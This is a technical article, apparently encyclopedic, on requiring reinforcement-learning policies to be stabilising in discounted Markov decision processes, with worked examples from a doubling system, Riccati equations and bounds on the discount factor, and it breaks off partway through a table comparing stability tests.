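# Requiring learned policies to be stabilising in discounted Markov decision processes

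## Background: discounted decision problems and what makes a policy stabilising

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error which action to take in each situation. It usually aims to minimise the total discounted cost, in which later costs count for less than earlier ones. Control theory, the engineering discipline behind autopilots and process plants, tends to start by requiring that the system settle at a target state and return there after a disturbance. A policy, or rule for choosing actions, is stabilising if it achieves this. A policy that is optimal for a discounted cost can still let the state move further and further from the target without limit, although the two aims often agree. Kushwaha and Biron (2025) note in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* that ordinary reinforcement learning offers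 no guarantee against this. One remedy is to make stability a requirement of the learning problem, so that only stabilising policies are considered.

### The discounted problem

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a model of repeated decisions. At each step the system is in some state x, a policy π picks an action u = π(x), and the system incurs a stage cost ℓ(x, u) and moves to a next state x⁺. The next state may be random, but its distribution depends only on x and u. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) compares how the two fields write this model. Reinforcement learning researchers write the dynamics as a probability distribution over the next state, while control engineers write x⁺ = f(x, u) plus a disturbance. The former maximise a reward and the latter minimise a cost, but these objectives are equivalent because a reward is a negative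 cost.

A very small system is enough to show most of what follows. Zanon, Gros and Palladino (2021), in *Stability-Constrained Markov Decision Processes Using MPC*, use a state that is a single number, with

x⁺ = 2x + u and ℓ(x, u) = x² + u².

The target is x = 0. With no action, the state doubles at every step. The cost increases with both distance from the target and control effort.

The value function of a policy is its expected total discounted cost from a given start,

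V(x) = E[ ℓ(x₀, u₀) + γ ℓ(x₁, u₁) + γ² ℓ(x₂, u₂) + … ], with x₀ = x,

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The lowest value that any policy can reach from x is the optimal value function V⋆(x). It satisfies the Bellman equation

V⋆(x) = min over u of { ℓ(x, u) + γ E[V⋆(x⁺)] },

which splits the whole future into one step and the rest. An action that attains the minimum is optimal in state x.

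One reason to discount costs is that their infinite sum may otherwise have no finite value. If every stage cost lies between 0 and 1, the discounted total cannot exceed 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, call this number the effective horizon because it sets the time scale on which future rewards still matter. For γ = 0.99, it is 100 steps. The weight on a cost then halves about every 69 steps, and a cost 1,000 steps away has a weight of roughly 0.00004. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) adds more informal reasons: the future is uncertain, the length of the process may be unknown, and people and animals seem to prefer immediate rewards.

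The other main reason is computational. Take two guesses at the value function, V₁ and V₂, that differ by at most d in any state, and substitute each into the right-hand side of the Bellman equation. The stage cost is the same in both, and averaging over next states cannot widen the gap, so for each action the two results differ by at most γd. Their minima over u also differ by at most γd. Each application of this "Bellman operator" therefore multiplies the bound on the gap by γ, which makes the operator a contraction. The equation thus has exactly one bounded solution, and repeated application converges to it from any bounded guess. According to Chen and colleagues, reaching an error of ε takes at most about 1/(1 − γ) times the logarithm of (initial error/ε) rounds, however many states there are.

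This argument needs bounded costs, but x² + u² is unbounded. *Unbounded Markov Dynamic Programming with Weighted Supremum Norm Perov Contractions* (2023) describes the usual fix, which is to measure the gap between two guesses relative to a weight function that may grow with the state. For linear systems with quadratic cost, the Riccati equation below provides a more direct route.

An alternative to discounting is to minimise the long-run average cost per step. To make this average well defined, Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*, assume that under every policy the system settles, at a uniform geometric rate, into a single long-run distribution. The doubling system violates this assumption under the policy that does nothing. Discounting lets the theory drop what is in effect a stability assumption about every policy, but the discounted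 objective does not itself ensure stability.

In the running example with γ = 1, a finite total of x² + u² implies that the state converges to 0, because the terms of a convergent series tend to 0. With γ < 1, a finite total only requires the discounted terms γᵏxₖ² to tend to 0, which can happen even while xₖ grows.

### Stability and Lyapunov's theorem

Once a policy π is fixed, it chooses every action, and the system becomes what control theory calls the closed loop, x⁺ = f(x, π(x)). We leave noise aside for now, because under persistent noise the state cannot come to rest at a point and the definitions need weakening. A state is an equilibrium if the closed loop stays there once it arrives. If we shift coordinates so that the target is x = 0, the target is an equilibrium when f(0, π(0)) = 0.

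Quan (2026), in *A Paradigm Transition Bridging Control Theory and Machine Learning*, uses the standard picture of a ball at the bottom of a bowl and a ball on top of a hill. Both are at equilibrium, but a small push sends only the second one away for good. The exact definitions, as Bof, Carli and Schenato (2018) give them in *Lyapunov Theory for Discrete Time Systems*, come in increasing strength:

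- The equilibrium is *stable* if for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that a start with ‖x₀‖ < δ keeps ‖xₖ‖ < ε at all later steps.
- It is *asymptotically stable* if it is stable and every start close enough to it also leads to xₖ → 0.
- It is *exponentially stable* if, near the target, ‖xₖ‖ ≤ C λᵏ ‖x₀‖ for some constants C > 0 and 0 < λ < 1.

A stabilising policy makes the target at least asymptotically stable. An exponentially stabilising policy also keeps the distance to the target after k steps below a bound of the form Cλᵏ, with λ < 1. For example, the closed loop x⁺ = x − x³ converges to 0 from small starts, but only about as fast as 1/√(2k), which is too slow to satisfy any such bound.

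The region of attraction is the set of starting states from which the state converges to the target, and it can be small. Suppose the action in the doubling system must lie between −1 and 1. From x = 1, the strongest possible correction gives x⁺ = 2 − 1 = 1, so the state stays at 1, and from any x > 1 it grows under every policy. By symmetry, no policy can have a region of attraction larger than −1 < x < 1. For a nonlinear system or one with limited actions, calling a policy "stable" therefore means little without specifying the starting states.

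Checking the definition directly would mean following every trajectory forever. The Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov found a way round this in the 1890s. Look for a continuous function W with W(0) = 0 and W(x) > 0 everywhere else, such that

W(f(x, π(x))) < W(x) for every x ≠ 0.

If W also grows without limit as ‖x‖ does, and the closed loop is continuous, then the target is asymptotically stable and the state converges to it from any starting point. W is then a Lyapunov function, which is similar to an energy that the closed loop keeps losing.

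To prove stability, let ε > 0 and let m be the smallest value of W on the states with ‖x‖ ≥ ε. Since m is positive, any start close enough to 0 has W(x₀) < m, and since W never rises, the state stays within distance ε of 0. For convergence, W(xₖ) keeps falling but cannot go below 0, so it approaches some limit c ≥ 0. If c were positive, the whole trajectory would lie in the set where c ≤ W(x) ≤ W(x₀), which is closed and bounded and does not contain the target. The one-step fall in W is continuous and positive on this set, so it has a positive minimum d there. After more than W(x₀)/d steps W would be negative, which is impossible. So c = 0, and the state converges to the target.

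If W is only guaranteed not to increase, the argument gives stability but not convergence. If the inequality holds only in part of the state space, then the closed loop cannot leave any bounded set of the form {x : W(x) ≤ c} inside that part, and the set belongs to the region of attraction. Engineers usually estimate the region of attraction this way. Quadratic bounds on W also give a convergence rate. If k₁‖x‖² ≤ W(x) ≤ k₂‖x‖² and W falls by at least k₃‖x‖² per step, then each step multiplies W by at most 1 − k₃/k₂, and the target is exponentially stable.

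Bof and colleagues also prove that, conversely, if a smooth closed loop is exponentially stable, a Lyapunov function exists near the target. Summing ‖xₖ‖² over enough steps of the trajectory produces one. This is not much help to a designer, because the construction assumes the stability that the designer wants to prove. Vernade and colleagues say that finding a suitable function is hard and that there is no general recipe.

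### The linear quadratic regulator

Linear systems are the exception. In the linear quadratic regulator (LQR) problem the dynamics are x⁺ = Ax + Bu and the stage cost is xᵀQx + uᵀRu, where the matrices Q and R set the price of distance and of effort. The optimal value function is then quadratic, V⋆(x) = xᵀPx. Putting this form into the Bellman equation and minimising over u gives a linear feedback u = −Kx with

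K = γ (R + γBᵀPB)⁻¹ BᵀPA,

P = Q + γAᵀPA − γAᵀPB K.

Substituting K into the equation for P gives the Riccati equation, whose solution determines both the cost and the policy. Stability is also easy to test here, because the feedback stabilises the system exactly when all eigenvalues of A − BK have absolute value below 1.

In the running example A = 2 and B = Q = R = 1, and the closed loop under u = −Kx is

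x⁺ = (2 − K)x, so that xₖ = (2 − K)ᵏ x₀.

The state converges to 0 from every initial state exactly when |2 − K| < 1, that is, when 1 < K < 3. Zanon and colleagues print the interval with K = 1 included, but at K = 1 the state stays where it began. The function W(x) = x² also proves the convergence condition, since W(x⁺) = (2 − K)² W(x).

| Gain K | Closed loop | Behaviour | Undiscounted cost from x₀ = 1 |
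|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | x⁺ = 2x | doubles every step | infinite |
| 1 | x⁺ = x | stays at the start | infinite |
| 1.618 | x⁺ = 0.382x | converges smoothly | 4.24 |
| 2 | x⁺ = 0 | reaches the target in one step | 5 |
| 2.9 | x⁺ = −0.9x | converges with alternating sign | 49.5 |
| 3 | x⁺ = −x | alternates forever | infinite |

With γ = 1 the Riccati equation reduces to P² − 4P − 1 = 0. Its positive root is P = 2 + √5 ≈ 4.24, and the optimal gain is K ≈ 1.618, well inside the interval. Without discounting, the Bellman equation gives V⋆(x⁺) − V⋆(x) = −ℓ(x, u) along the optimal path, so the optimal cost falls by exactly the stage cost at every step. As Vernade and colleagues point out, V⋆ is then a Lyapunov function, so the optimal policy is stabilising.

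Even this needs conditions. Bertsekas (2017), in *Stable Optimal Control and Semicontractive Dynamic Programming*, gives the two textbook ones. The system must be stabilisable, meaning that some linear feedback makes the closed loop converge, and detectable, meaning roughly that the state cannot drift away without affecting the cost. Detectability fails if we change the running example so that only effort has a cost, ℓ = u². The lowest-cost policy is then to do nothing, which has zero cost but lets the state double at every step. The Riccati equation for γ = 1 has two non-negative solutions, P = 0 for doing nothing and P = 3 for the best stabilising linear policy, which has K = 1.5. Bertsekas therefore distinguishes the lowest cost over all policies from the lowest cost over stable ones.

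### The stability-constrained problem

Zanon and colleagues carry the same distinction over to discounted problems. They write Πₛ for the set of all policies that stabilise the system and pose the problem

minimise E[ Σ γᵏ ℓ(xₖ, π(xₖ)) ] over π in Πₛ.

Requiring the policy to be stabilising reduces the set of candidate policies but leaves the objective, including the discount factor, unchanged. If the ordinary optimal policy is stabilising, it also solves the constrained problem. Otherwise the solution, if there is one, is the stabilising policy with the best objective value.

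For linear feedback in the running example everything can be written out. The stage cost is (1 + K²)x², each step multiplies x² by (2 − K)², and summing the geometric series gives

V(x) = (1 + K²) x² / (1 − γ(2 − K)²).

This formula holds whenever √γ |2 − K| < 1, a weaker condition than |2 − K| < 1. *Model-Free Output Feedback Stabilization via Policy Gradient Methods* (2026) states the matrix version, in which the largest absolute eigenvalue of the closed loop replaces |2 − K|. The constrained problem is to minimise V over 1 < K < 3.

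The endpoints of that interval are not stabilising, so the candidate set is open and a minimum may not exist, because the cost may keep decreasing as K approaches 1 without reaching a lowest value. Zanon and colleagues recommend using a slightly smaller closed set, such as 1.05 ≤ K ≤ 2.95, which also leaves some room for numerical error.

With more than one state variable, the candidate set can also be non-convex. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods for the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2018) gives a three-dimensional example with two feedback matrices, each of which puts all eigenvalues of the closed loop at 0, the most stable value for a linear system. Their average produces eigenvalues of about ±2.24, so the state can more than double at each step. A learning algorithm that moves in a straight line from one stabilising policy to another may therefore pass through unstable ones,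 and optimisation methods that rely on convex constraint sets do not apply directly.

### Stability and safety

Writers on safe learning use "safety" in more than one sense. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) counts a stability guarantee as one kind of safety constraint, alongside limits on the state and the action. *Safe Control with Learned Certificates* (Dawson, Gao and Fan, 2022) calls a system safe if it never enters a given set of forbidden states, and stable if it meets the definition above. This narrower usage is clearer because neither property implies the other.

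In the running example with x₀ = 1, suppose that states below −0.5 are forbidden. The gain K = 2.9 is stabilising, but its first step lands at −0.9, inside the forbidden region. With K = 1.5 the state goes 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on, staying well clear of that region. With K = 1 the state stays at 1 forever, which is safe but gets no closer to the target. Stability rules out this last kind of failure, along with slow drift and divergence, for all future time, whereas a constraint checked over N steps does not cover step N + 1. But a stabilising policy can still take the state far from the target before it converges, because the constant C in the definition of exponential stability can be large.

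A Lyapunov function gives some protection before the state converges. The closed loop cannot leave a set {x : W(x) ≤ c}, so a state that starts in such a set never reaches a forbidden region outside it. In the example, with W = x², the state stays within |x| ≤ 1 under every stabilising gain. For forbidden regions that extend into the set, designers use a separate certificate called a barrier function to prove that the state never crosses a chosen boundary.

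The two requirements also fit into an MDP differently. Zanon and colleagues encode forbidden states by giving them infinite stage cost, which stays infinite under any positive discount factor. Convergence cannot be encoded this way because it is a property of the whole trajectory, so no single state violates it.

The barrier and Lyapunov conditions can conflict. Dawson and colleagues describe a controller that handles this by relaxing the Lyapunov condition while keeping the barrier condition strict. This controller can deadlock. If an obstacle stands between a robot and its goal, there may be no safe direction that reduces W, so the robot stops.

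## Why the best discounted policy can be unstable

With γ = 1, the optimal gain in the running example is K ≈ 1.618, which stabilises the system. Discounting lowers the optimal gain, and for small γ it falls outside the stabilising interval 1 < K < 3. *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions* (Long, Cortés and Atanasov, 2025) traces this example to *Stability Analysis of Discrete-Time Infinite-Horizon Optimal Control with Discounted Cost* (Postoyan, Busoniu and colleagues, 2017).

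### The running example for any discount factor

The optimal value function is quadratic, V⋆(x) = Px², so with u = −Kx the Bellman equation becomes

P = 1 + min over K of { K² + γP(2 − K)² }.

Here K² is the cost of effort now, and γP(2 − K)² is the discounted cost of everything that follows. Setting the derivative with respect to K to zero gives

K = 2γP/(1 + γP),

and substituting this back gives

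P = 1 + 4γP/(1 + γP).

Multiplying out turns the last equation into γP² + (1 − 5γ)P − 1 = 0, whose positive root is

P = [5γ − 1 + √((5γ − 1)² + 4γ)] / (2γ).

The closed loop is x⁺ = (2 − K)x = 2x/(1 + γP), which converges if and only if γP > 1. Substituting y = γP into the quadratic gives γ = y(1 + y)/(1 + 5y), which increases with y and equals 1/3 at y = 1. The optimal policy is therefore stabilising if and only if γ > 1/3. At γ = 1/3, P = 3 and K = 1, so the state stays at its initial value.

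| γ | P | Optimal K | Growth factor 2 − K | State after 10 steps from x₀ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.53 | 0.27 | 1.73 | 246 |
| 0.2 | 2.24 | 0.62 | 1.38 | 25 |
| 0.3 | 2.84 | 0.92 | 1.08 | 2.2 |
| 1/3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 3.56 | 1.28 | 0.72 | 0.037 |
| 0.9 | 4.16 | 1.58 | 0.42 | 0.0002 |
| 1 | 4.24 | 1.62 | 0.38 | 0.00007 |

At γ = 0.1 the state grows about 246-fold in ten steps, yet the total discounted cost from x = 1 is only 1.53. The stage cost at step ten is about 65,000, but its discount weight is 10⁻¹⁰, so it adds less than 0.00001 to the total. Each term of the discounted sum is 0.1 × 1.73² ≈ 0.30 times the one before, so the first three terms make up 97% of the total. Doing nothing gives a total cost of 1.67, slightly more than the optimum, while every stabilising linear policy gives more than 2.2. These figures come from solving the Bellman equation exactly, so better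 training or a larger neural network would not remove the instability.

Learning can add a separate problem, because an algorithm may converge to the wrong solution of the Bellman equation. The quadratic for P also has a negative root, which satisfies the equation although a sum of non-negative costs cannot be negative. *Is Bellman Equation Enough for Learning Control?* (You, Molu and Abraham, 2025) shows that under standard conditions an undiscounted linear quadratic problem with n state variables has at least "2n choose n" such solutions, which is 2 for one variable and 184,756 for ten. Only one of them gives a stable closed loop, and with discounting at most one does. In the running example at γ = 0.1, neither root does, and the negative one, P ≈ −6.53, gives x⁺ ≈ 5.77x. The paper also finds that methods which learn a value function by reducing the error in the Bellman equation can converge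 to an unstable solution. In that case the algorithm has missed the optimal policy, whereas at γ = 0.1 the optimal policy is itself unstable.

### Discounting as a change to the dynamics

The same thing can happen in any linear system with quadratic cost. Multiply the state and the action at step k by γ^(k/2), and call the results x̂ₖ and ûₖ. The square of this factor is γᵏ, so it absorbs the discount:

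Σ γᵏ (xₖᵀQxₖ + uₖᵀRuₖ) = Σ (x̂ₖᵀQx̂ₖ + ûₖᵀRûₖ).

The rescaled variables follow their own dynamics,

x̂ₖ₊₁ = √γ A x̂ₖ + √γ B ûₖ.

The discounted problem for A and B is therefore the undiscounted LQR problem for √γA and √γB. Gaitsgory, Grüne and colleagues (2017) write out this argument in *Stabilization of strictly dissipative discrete time systems with discounted optimal control* because it seemed to be common knowledge but they could find no reference for it. In continuous time, as You and colleagues show, discounting shifts all eigenvalues of A to the left by the same amount, so the controller is again designed for a more stable system than the real one.

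The standard LQR theorem then guarantees only that √γ(A − BK) is stable, which means that the eigenvalues of A − BK have absolute value below 1/√γ rather than below 1. For γ = 0.1 this limit is 3.16, well above the growth factor of 1.73 in the running example. For γ = 0.99 it is about 1.005, which would still allow roughly 150-fold growth over 1,000 steps. Whether the state grows under the optimal policy depends on the system and the cost. In the running example, it does not grow for any γ above 1/3.

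Nonlinear systems have no such exact rescaling, but the discounted sum behaves similarly. Zanon and colleagues point out that the sum stays finite as long as the stage cost grows by a factor of less than 1/γ per step.

The Bellman equation shows what happens to the value function as the system runs. Without noise, V⋆(x) = ℓ(x, u) + γV⋆(x⁺) under the optimal action, which rearranges to

V⋆(x⁺) − V⋆(x) = [ (1 − γ)V⋆(x) − ℓ(x, u) ] / γ.

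With γ = 1, only the −ℓ(x, u) term remains. With γ < 1, V⋆ rises wherever the stage cost is less than (1 − γ)V⋆(x). *Discounted LQR* (de Brusse, Daafouz and colleagues, 2025) points out that V⋆ is a Lyapunov function for the scaled system x⁺ = √γ(A − BK)x, but in general need not be one for the real closed loop x⁺ = (A − BK)x. In the running example at γ = 0.1, each step multiplies V⋆ by 0.30 in the scaled system and by 3.0 in the real closed loop.

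However, the closed loop can be stable even if the optimal value function sometimes rises. Gaitsgory and colleagues couple two doubling systems, each with its own control input, so that the first state also feeds into the second. At γ = 0.334, the optimal value function increases slightly from some states, yet the closed loop converges because its eigenvalues have absolute value 0.949. It becomes unstable only when γ falls below about 0.311. Bounds on γ that rely on V⋆ falling at every step can therefore be stricter than necessary.

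Some learning methods deliberately use the rescaling. If γ is below 1 divided by the square of the largest absolute eigenvalue of A, doing nothing has a finite discounted cost. *Learning Stabilizing Policies via an Unstable Subspace Representation* (2025) starts from such a γ, improves the policy, raises γ a little and repeats. *Model-Free Output Feedback Stabilization via Policy Gradient Methods* also uses the discounted cost mainly to find a stabilising policy. In the running example, doing nothing has finite cost for γ < 0.25. Optimising at γ = 0.2 gives K ≈ 0.62, which does not stabilise the system but has finite cost for any γ up to 0.52. Starting from that policy, we can optimise at γ = 0.5 and obtain K ≈ 1.28, which is stabilising.

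### When raising the discount factor destroys stability

The running example suggests that stability appears at some threshold and then persists as γ increases. De Brusse and colleagues show that this is not true in general. Their example has two state variables and one input:

A = [ −0.97, 0 ; 3.88, 0.97 ], B = [ 2 ; −1 ], Q = diag(2, 3), R = 5,

where semicolons separate the rows. The cost penalises both states and the action, and the system is stabilisable. Its eigenvalues without control are 0.97 and −0.97, so it converges slowly if left alone. At γ = 0 the future has no weight, the optimal policy does nothing, and the closed loop is stable for that reason alone. As γ increases, the optimal closed loop becomes unstable at about 0.02 and stays so until about 0.12. Above that it is stable again, all the way to γ = 1.

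We can see why by solving the Riccati equation at γ = 0.05 and following the state from (0, 1). Without control, the second variable falls to 0.970 after one step and 0.941 after two. The optimal action lowers it to 0.953 after one step but also raises the first variable from 0 to 0.034. At the next step, almost four times the first variable is added to the second, which therefore rises to 1.034. The larger eigenvalue of the closed loop is about 1.026, so the state eventually grows by about 2.6% per step.

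With γ = 0.05, a cost two steps away has a weight of only 0.0025, so a small gain now outweighs a larger loss later. At a still smaller γ, the optimal policy barely acts and the system stays stable, as it would without control. With a larger γ, the later loss has enough weight to change the action. A system that is stable without control can thus become unstable under its optimal discounted policy, and passing a stability test at one discount factor does not guarantee stability at a higher one.

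De Brusse and colleagues note that when Q and R are positive definite, as they are here, a γ close enough to 1 always restores stability.

### Costs that ignore the state

An optimal policy can also be unstable because of the cost function. If the cost in the running example penalises only effort, ℓ = u², then doing nothing is optimal for every γ, including γ = 1. Zanon and colleagues observe that the value function is 0 everywhere in this case. Monitoring it would therefore give no warning that the state is diverging. Raising γ does not help either, because the cost does not penalise divergence.

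The discounted Riccati equation for this cost is P = 4γP/(1 + γP). Besides P = 0, it has the solution P = 4 − 1/γ, which is positive for γ > 1/4. Bertsekas shows that repeated application of the Bellman operator converges to this second solution from any positive starting value of P, and stays at P = 0 only if it starts there. The corresponding gain is K = (4γ − 1)/(2γ), and the closed loop is

x⁺ = x/(2γ),

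which is stable only for γ > 1/2. At γ = 0.9, for example, an algorithm with a positive initial guess would return K ≈ 1.44, a stabilising policy that costs more than doing nothing. Between γ = 1/4 and γ = 1/2 it would also return a policy that acts, but discounting makes that policy too weak to stabilise the system.

Constraints can sometimes make the optimal policy stabilising when the cost alone does not. In the same problem, Gaitsgory and colleagues require the state to stay between −1 and 1 and the action to stay between −2 and 2. Doing nothing then violates the state constraint from every starting state except 0. The feedback from the second solution satisfies both constraints, and for γ between 1/2 and 1 the optimal policy is stabilising.

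The usual way to rule out costs like u² is to assume detectability. For a linear system, write the state cost as xᵀQx = ‖Cx‖², where Q = CᵀC. The system is detectable if, whenever the action and Cx both tend to 0, the state x does too. The cost need not include every state variable. Suppose a cart has position p and velocity v, with p⁺ = p + v, and the cost penalises only p and the action. If p tends to 0, then so does v = p⁺ − p, so the system is detectable.

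For nonlinear systems, Gaitsgory and colleagues state a version that uses an auxiliary function W. With the target at 0, there must be a continuous W ≥ 0, bounded above by a non-decreasing function of ‖x‖ that vanishes at 0, such that

W(f(x, u)) − W(x) ≤ −α(‖x‖) + χ(ℓ(x, u))

for every state and action. Here α and χ are continuous, start at 0 and increase without limit. The inequality forces W to fall whenever the state is far from the target but the stage cost is small. Since W cannot fall below zero, the state cannot stay away from the target at negligible cost forever. For ℓ = x² + u² we can take W = 0 and α(r) = r², with χ the identity. For ℓ = u² no W works in the unconstrained problem: under u = 0 it would have to fall by at least α(|x₀|) at every step while the state doubles, and would eventually become negative.

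Discounting can still cause instability when the system is detectable. The original running example is detectable, yet it is unstable for γ < 1/3. Postoyan and colleagues combine detectability with a controllability assumption and prove a weaker form of stability for nonlinear systems. From any bounded set of starting states, the optimal policy brings the state into a neighbourhood of the target, and choosing γ close enough to 1 makes this neighbourhood as small as desired.

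## How high the discount factor must be

How close to 1 the discount factor must be depends on the system. By the identity for V⋆(x⁺) − V⋆(x) above, the optimal value function falls at a step exactly when

ℓ(x, u) > (1 − γ) V⋆(x).

Most known bounds on γ are ways of guaranteeing this inequality at every state except the target.

### A bound from the value function

Gaitsgory, Grüne and colleagues (2016), in *Stabilization with discounted optimal control*, compare the value function with the smallest possible cost of a single step. They assume that the stage cost grows without limit with distance from the target, that V⋆ tends to zero at the target, and that some constant C satisfies

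V⋆(x) ≤ C · min over u of ℓ(x, u), with C < 1/(1 − γ).

The optimal policy is then stabilising. The proof is short. The optimal action costs at least V⋆(x)/C, and putting this into the identity gives

V⋆(x⁺) ≤ [(1 − 1/C)/γ] V⋆(x).

The factor in brackets is below 1 exactly when C < 1/(1 − γ). V⋆ then shrinks geometrically and is a Lyapunov function. C is the total future cost as a multiple of the smallest cost of the current step, so the condition means that the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), must be longer than C steps.

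C still depends on γ through V⋆. We can remove this dependence because discounting non-negative costs only lowers their sum, so V⋆ never exceeds the undiscounted optimal value. If that undiscounted value is at most B times the state cost xᵀQx, then C = B works for every γ, and the optimal policy is stabilising whenever

γ > 1 − 1/B.

Moldenhauer, Worthmann and colleagues (2026), in *Discounted MPC and infinite-horizon optimal control under plant-model mismatch*, find the same threshold when the model is exact and the horizon is infinite. They also show that the distance after k steps, measured as √(xᵀQx), is at most √B (1 − α/B)^(k/2) times the initial distance, where α = [1 − B(1 − γ)]/γ.

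In the running example B = 2 + √5 ≈ 4.24, so γ > 0.764 suffices. Using the value function for the actual γ gives a slightly lower threshold. The condition is then P < 1/(1 − γ). Setting P = 1/(1 − γ) in the quadratic γP² + (1 − 5γ)P − 1 = 0 and multiplying by (1 − γ)² gives

γ + (1 − 5γ)(1 − γ) − (1 − γ)² = 4γ² − 3γ = 0,

so the threshold is γ = 0.75. The true threshold is 1/3. Most of the gap arises because both bounds compare V⋆ with x² alone, although the optimal policy also pays for effort. Gaitsgory and colleagues therefore offer a weaker condition, V⋆(x) ≤ C ℓ(x, u) with u the optimal action and again C < 1/(1 − γ). In the running example it gives exactly 1/3, but checking it requires the optimal policy.

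For an inverted pendulum controlled every 0.1 seconds, Moldenhauer and colleagues estimate B ≈ 9.6 by simulating a simple controller from a grid of starting states, which gives a threshold of about 0.90. If the controller acted every 0.01 seconds, the same movement would take ten times as many steps, so B would be roughly ten times larger and the threshold would be about 0.99. A discount factor that is high enough at one sampling rate may therefore be too low at a faster one.

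Finding a valid C does not require solving the Bellman equation. Any controller that makes the stage cost decay will do. Gaitsgory and colleagues call a system asymptotically controllable with respect to the cost if, from every x₀, some sequence of actions achieves

ℓ(xₖ, uₖ) ≤ M λᵏ · min over u of ℓ(x₀, u)

for fixed M > 0 and 0 < λ < 1. Summing the geometric series gives C = M/(1 − γλ), and C < 1/(1 − γ) becomes

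γ > (M − 1)/(M − λ).

For u = −Kx in the running example, M = 1 + K² and λ = (2 − K)², so the threshold is K²/(4K − 3). With K = 2, which brings the state to the target in one step, the threshold is 0.8. It is lowest at K = 1.5, where it is again 0.75.

The threshold also depends on the shape of the cost. Suppose a controller keeps |xₖ| ≤ 2 · 0.5ᵏ |x₀| and the cost penalises only distance from the origin. The threshold is 0.8 for the cost x² and 0.67 for the cost |x|, because squaring amplifies the temporary growth that the factor 2 allows.

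### Semiglobal practical stability

The comparison with the smallest stage cost fails when the cost ignores part of the state, as in the earlier example of a cart whose velocity costs nothing. The stage cost can then be zero while V⋆ is positive. Detectability fills this gap. De Brusse, Granzotto and colleagues (2024), in *Policy iteration for discrete-time systems with discounted costs*, use the earlier inequality for the auxiliary function W, with χ the identity and a in place of α:

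W(f(x, u)) − W(x) ≤ −a(‖x‖) + ℓ(x, u).

Let b(‖x‖) be an upper bound on V⋆(x), and consider Y = V⋆ + W/γ. When we add the two inequalities the stage cost cancels, which leaves

Y(x⁺) − Y(x) ≤ [(1 − γ) b(‖x‖) − a(‖x‖)] / γ.

Y falls wherever a(‖x‖) exceeds (1 − γ) b(‖x‖). If some γ₀ < 1 satisfies (1 − γ₀) b(r) ≤ a(r) at every distance r, then the optimal policy is stabilising from every starting state for all γ > γ₀. If a(r) = a₀r², b(r) = b₀r², and W grows at most quadratically, convergence is exponential for γ > 1 − a₀/b₀.

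The functions a and b can have different shapes. For example, near the target V⋆ might shrink like r² while a shrinks like r⁴. The ratio b/a then grows without limit as r tends to 0, so for every γ < 1 there is a small region around the target where the argument fails. The ratio can also grow without limit far from the target. But it is bounded on any range of distances between a small δ and a large Δ, so a γ close enough to 1 makes Y fall throughout that range.

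This is the weaker form of stability mentioned earlier, called semiglobal practical stability. For every Δ, however large, and every δ > 0, however small, there is a γ₀ < 1 such that for all γ between γ₀ and 1, every start with ‖x₀‖ ≤ Δ satisfies

‖xₖ‖ ≤ max{ β(‖x₀‖, k), δ } at every step k,

where β decreases to 0 as k grows. "Semiglobal" refers to Δ, since any bounded set of starts is allowed but a larger one may need a larger γ. "Practical" refers to δ, since the state may keep moving within that distance of the target. The 2014 paper *Stability of infinite-horizon optimal control with discounted cost* proves that if the undiscounted optimal policy is stabilising from every start, under suitable conditions, then the discounted one has this weaker property. It also treats bounded stage costs, which are common in reinforcement learning.

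In their 2017 paper, Postoyan and colleagues give b₀/(a₀ + b₀) as a threshold for exponential stability. For linear systems, W and a₀ come from solving a linear matrix inequality (LMI), a convex constraint on matrices that standard solvers can handle. In the running example, the best choice is W = 0, with a₀ = 1 and b₀ = 4.24, so the threshold is 0.809. The later formula 1 − a₀/b₀ always gives a lower threshold, here 0.764, the same as 1 − 1/B. Certificates that compare the value function several steps apart can lower the threshold further.

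### Tests for linear systems

For LQR we can check stability directly from the eigenvalues of A − BK. Tests based on the value function are still useful when an algorithm has learned that function from data and the model is unknown or uncertain. In *Discounted LQR*, de Brusse and colleagues compare four such tests. For a symmetric matrix M, M ≻ 0 means xᵀMx > 0 for every x ≠ 0.

The simplest is the *state-cost test*,

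Q + (γ − 1)P ≻ 0.

It is the condition C < 1/(1 − γ) in matrix form, so its threshold in the running example is 0.75. Adding the cost of the optimal action gives the *full-cost test*,

Q + KᵀRK + (γ − 1)P ≻ 0,

which holds exactly when V⋆ falls at every step. A different relaxation uses the input matrix B. We can call it the *input test*:

Q + γ²PBR⁻¹BᵀP + (γ − 1)P ≻ 0.

To see why it works, write the closed loop as F = A − BK. The Riccati equation rearranges to

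FᵀSF = P − Q, where S = γP + γ²PBR⁻¹BᵀP.

The input test is the condition S − (P − Q) ≻ 0, which implies S − FᵀSF ≻ 0. Therefore xᵀSx decreases at every step and is a Lyapunov function, even where V⋆ is not. De Brusse and colleagues prove the result differently, by showing that an eigenvalue of absolute value 1 or more would contradict the test.

Their *exact test* allows any quadratic correction to the value function. The optimal policy is stabilising if and only if some symmetric matrix X satisfies γP + X ≻ 0 and

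Q + KᵀRK + (γ − 1)P + X − FᵀXF ≻ 0.

These inequalities are the conditions for xᵀ(γP + X)x to be a Lyapunov function. Every stable linear closed loop has a quadratic Lyapunov function, so a suitable X exists whenever the closed loop is stable. Setting X = 0 gives the full-cost test, and setting X = γ²PBR⁻¹BᵀP gives the input test.

X may be positive, negative or of mixed sign. This freedom is convenient but not essential, because multiplying a Lyapunov function by a large enough constant always makes X positive. The paper nevertheless calls the freedom key to the exact result. The more important difference between X and the detectability function W is that X only has to satisfy its condition for the optimal action, while W must satisfy its inequality for every possible action.

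The table gives the discount factors that each test certifies in three examples. The coupled system is the pair of doubling systems from Gaitsgory and colleagues, and the last column covers the two-variable example in which raising γ destroys stability. The value 0.315 comes from solving the coupled system's Riccati equation numerically.

| Test | Needs, besides γ | Running example | Coupled doubling systems | Example where stability is lost and regained |
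|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-cost | Q, P | above 0.75 | above 0.846 | at most 0.97 to 1 |
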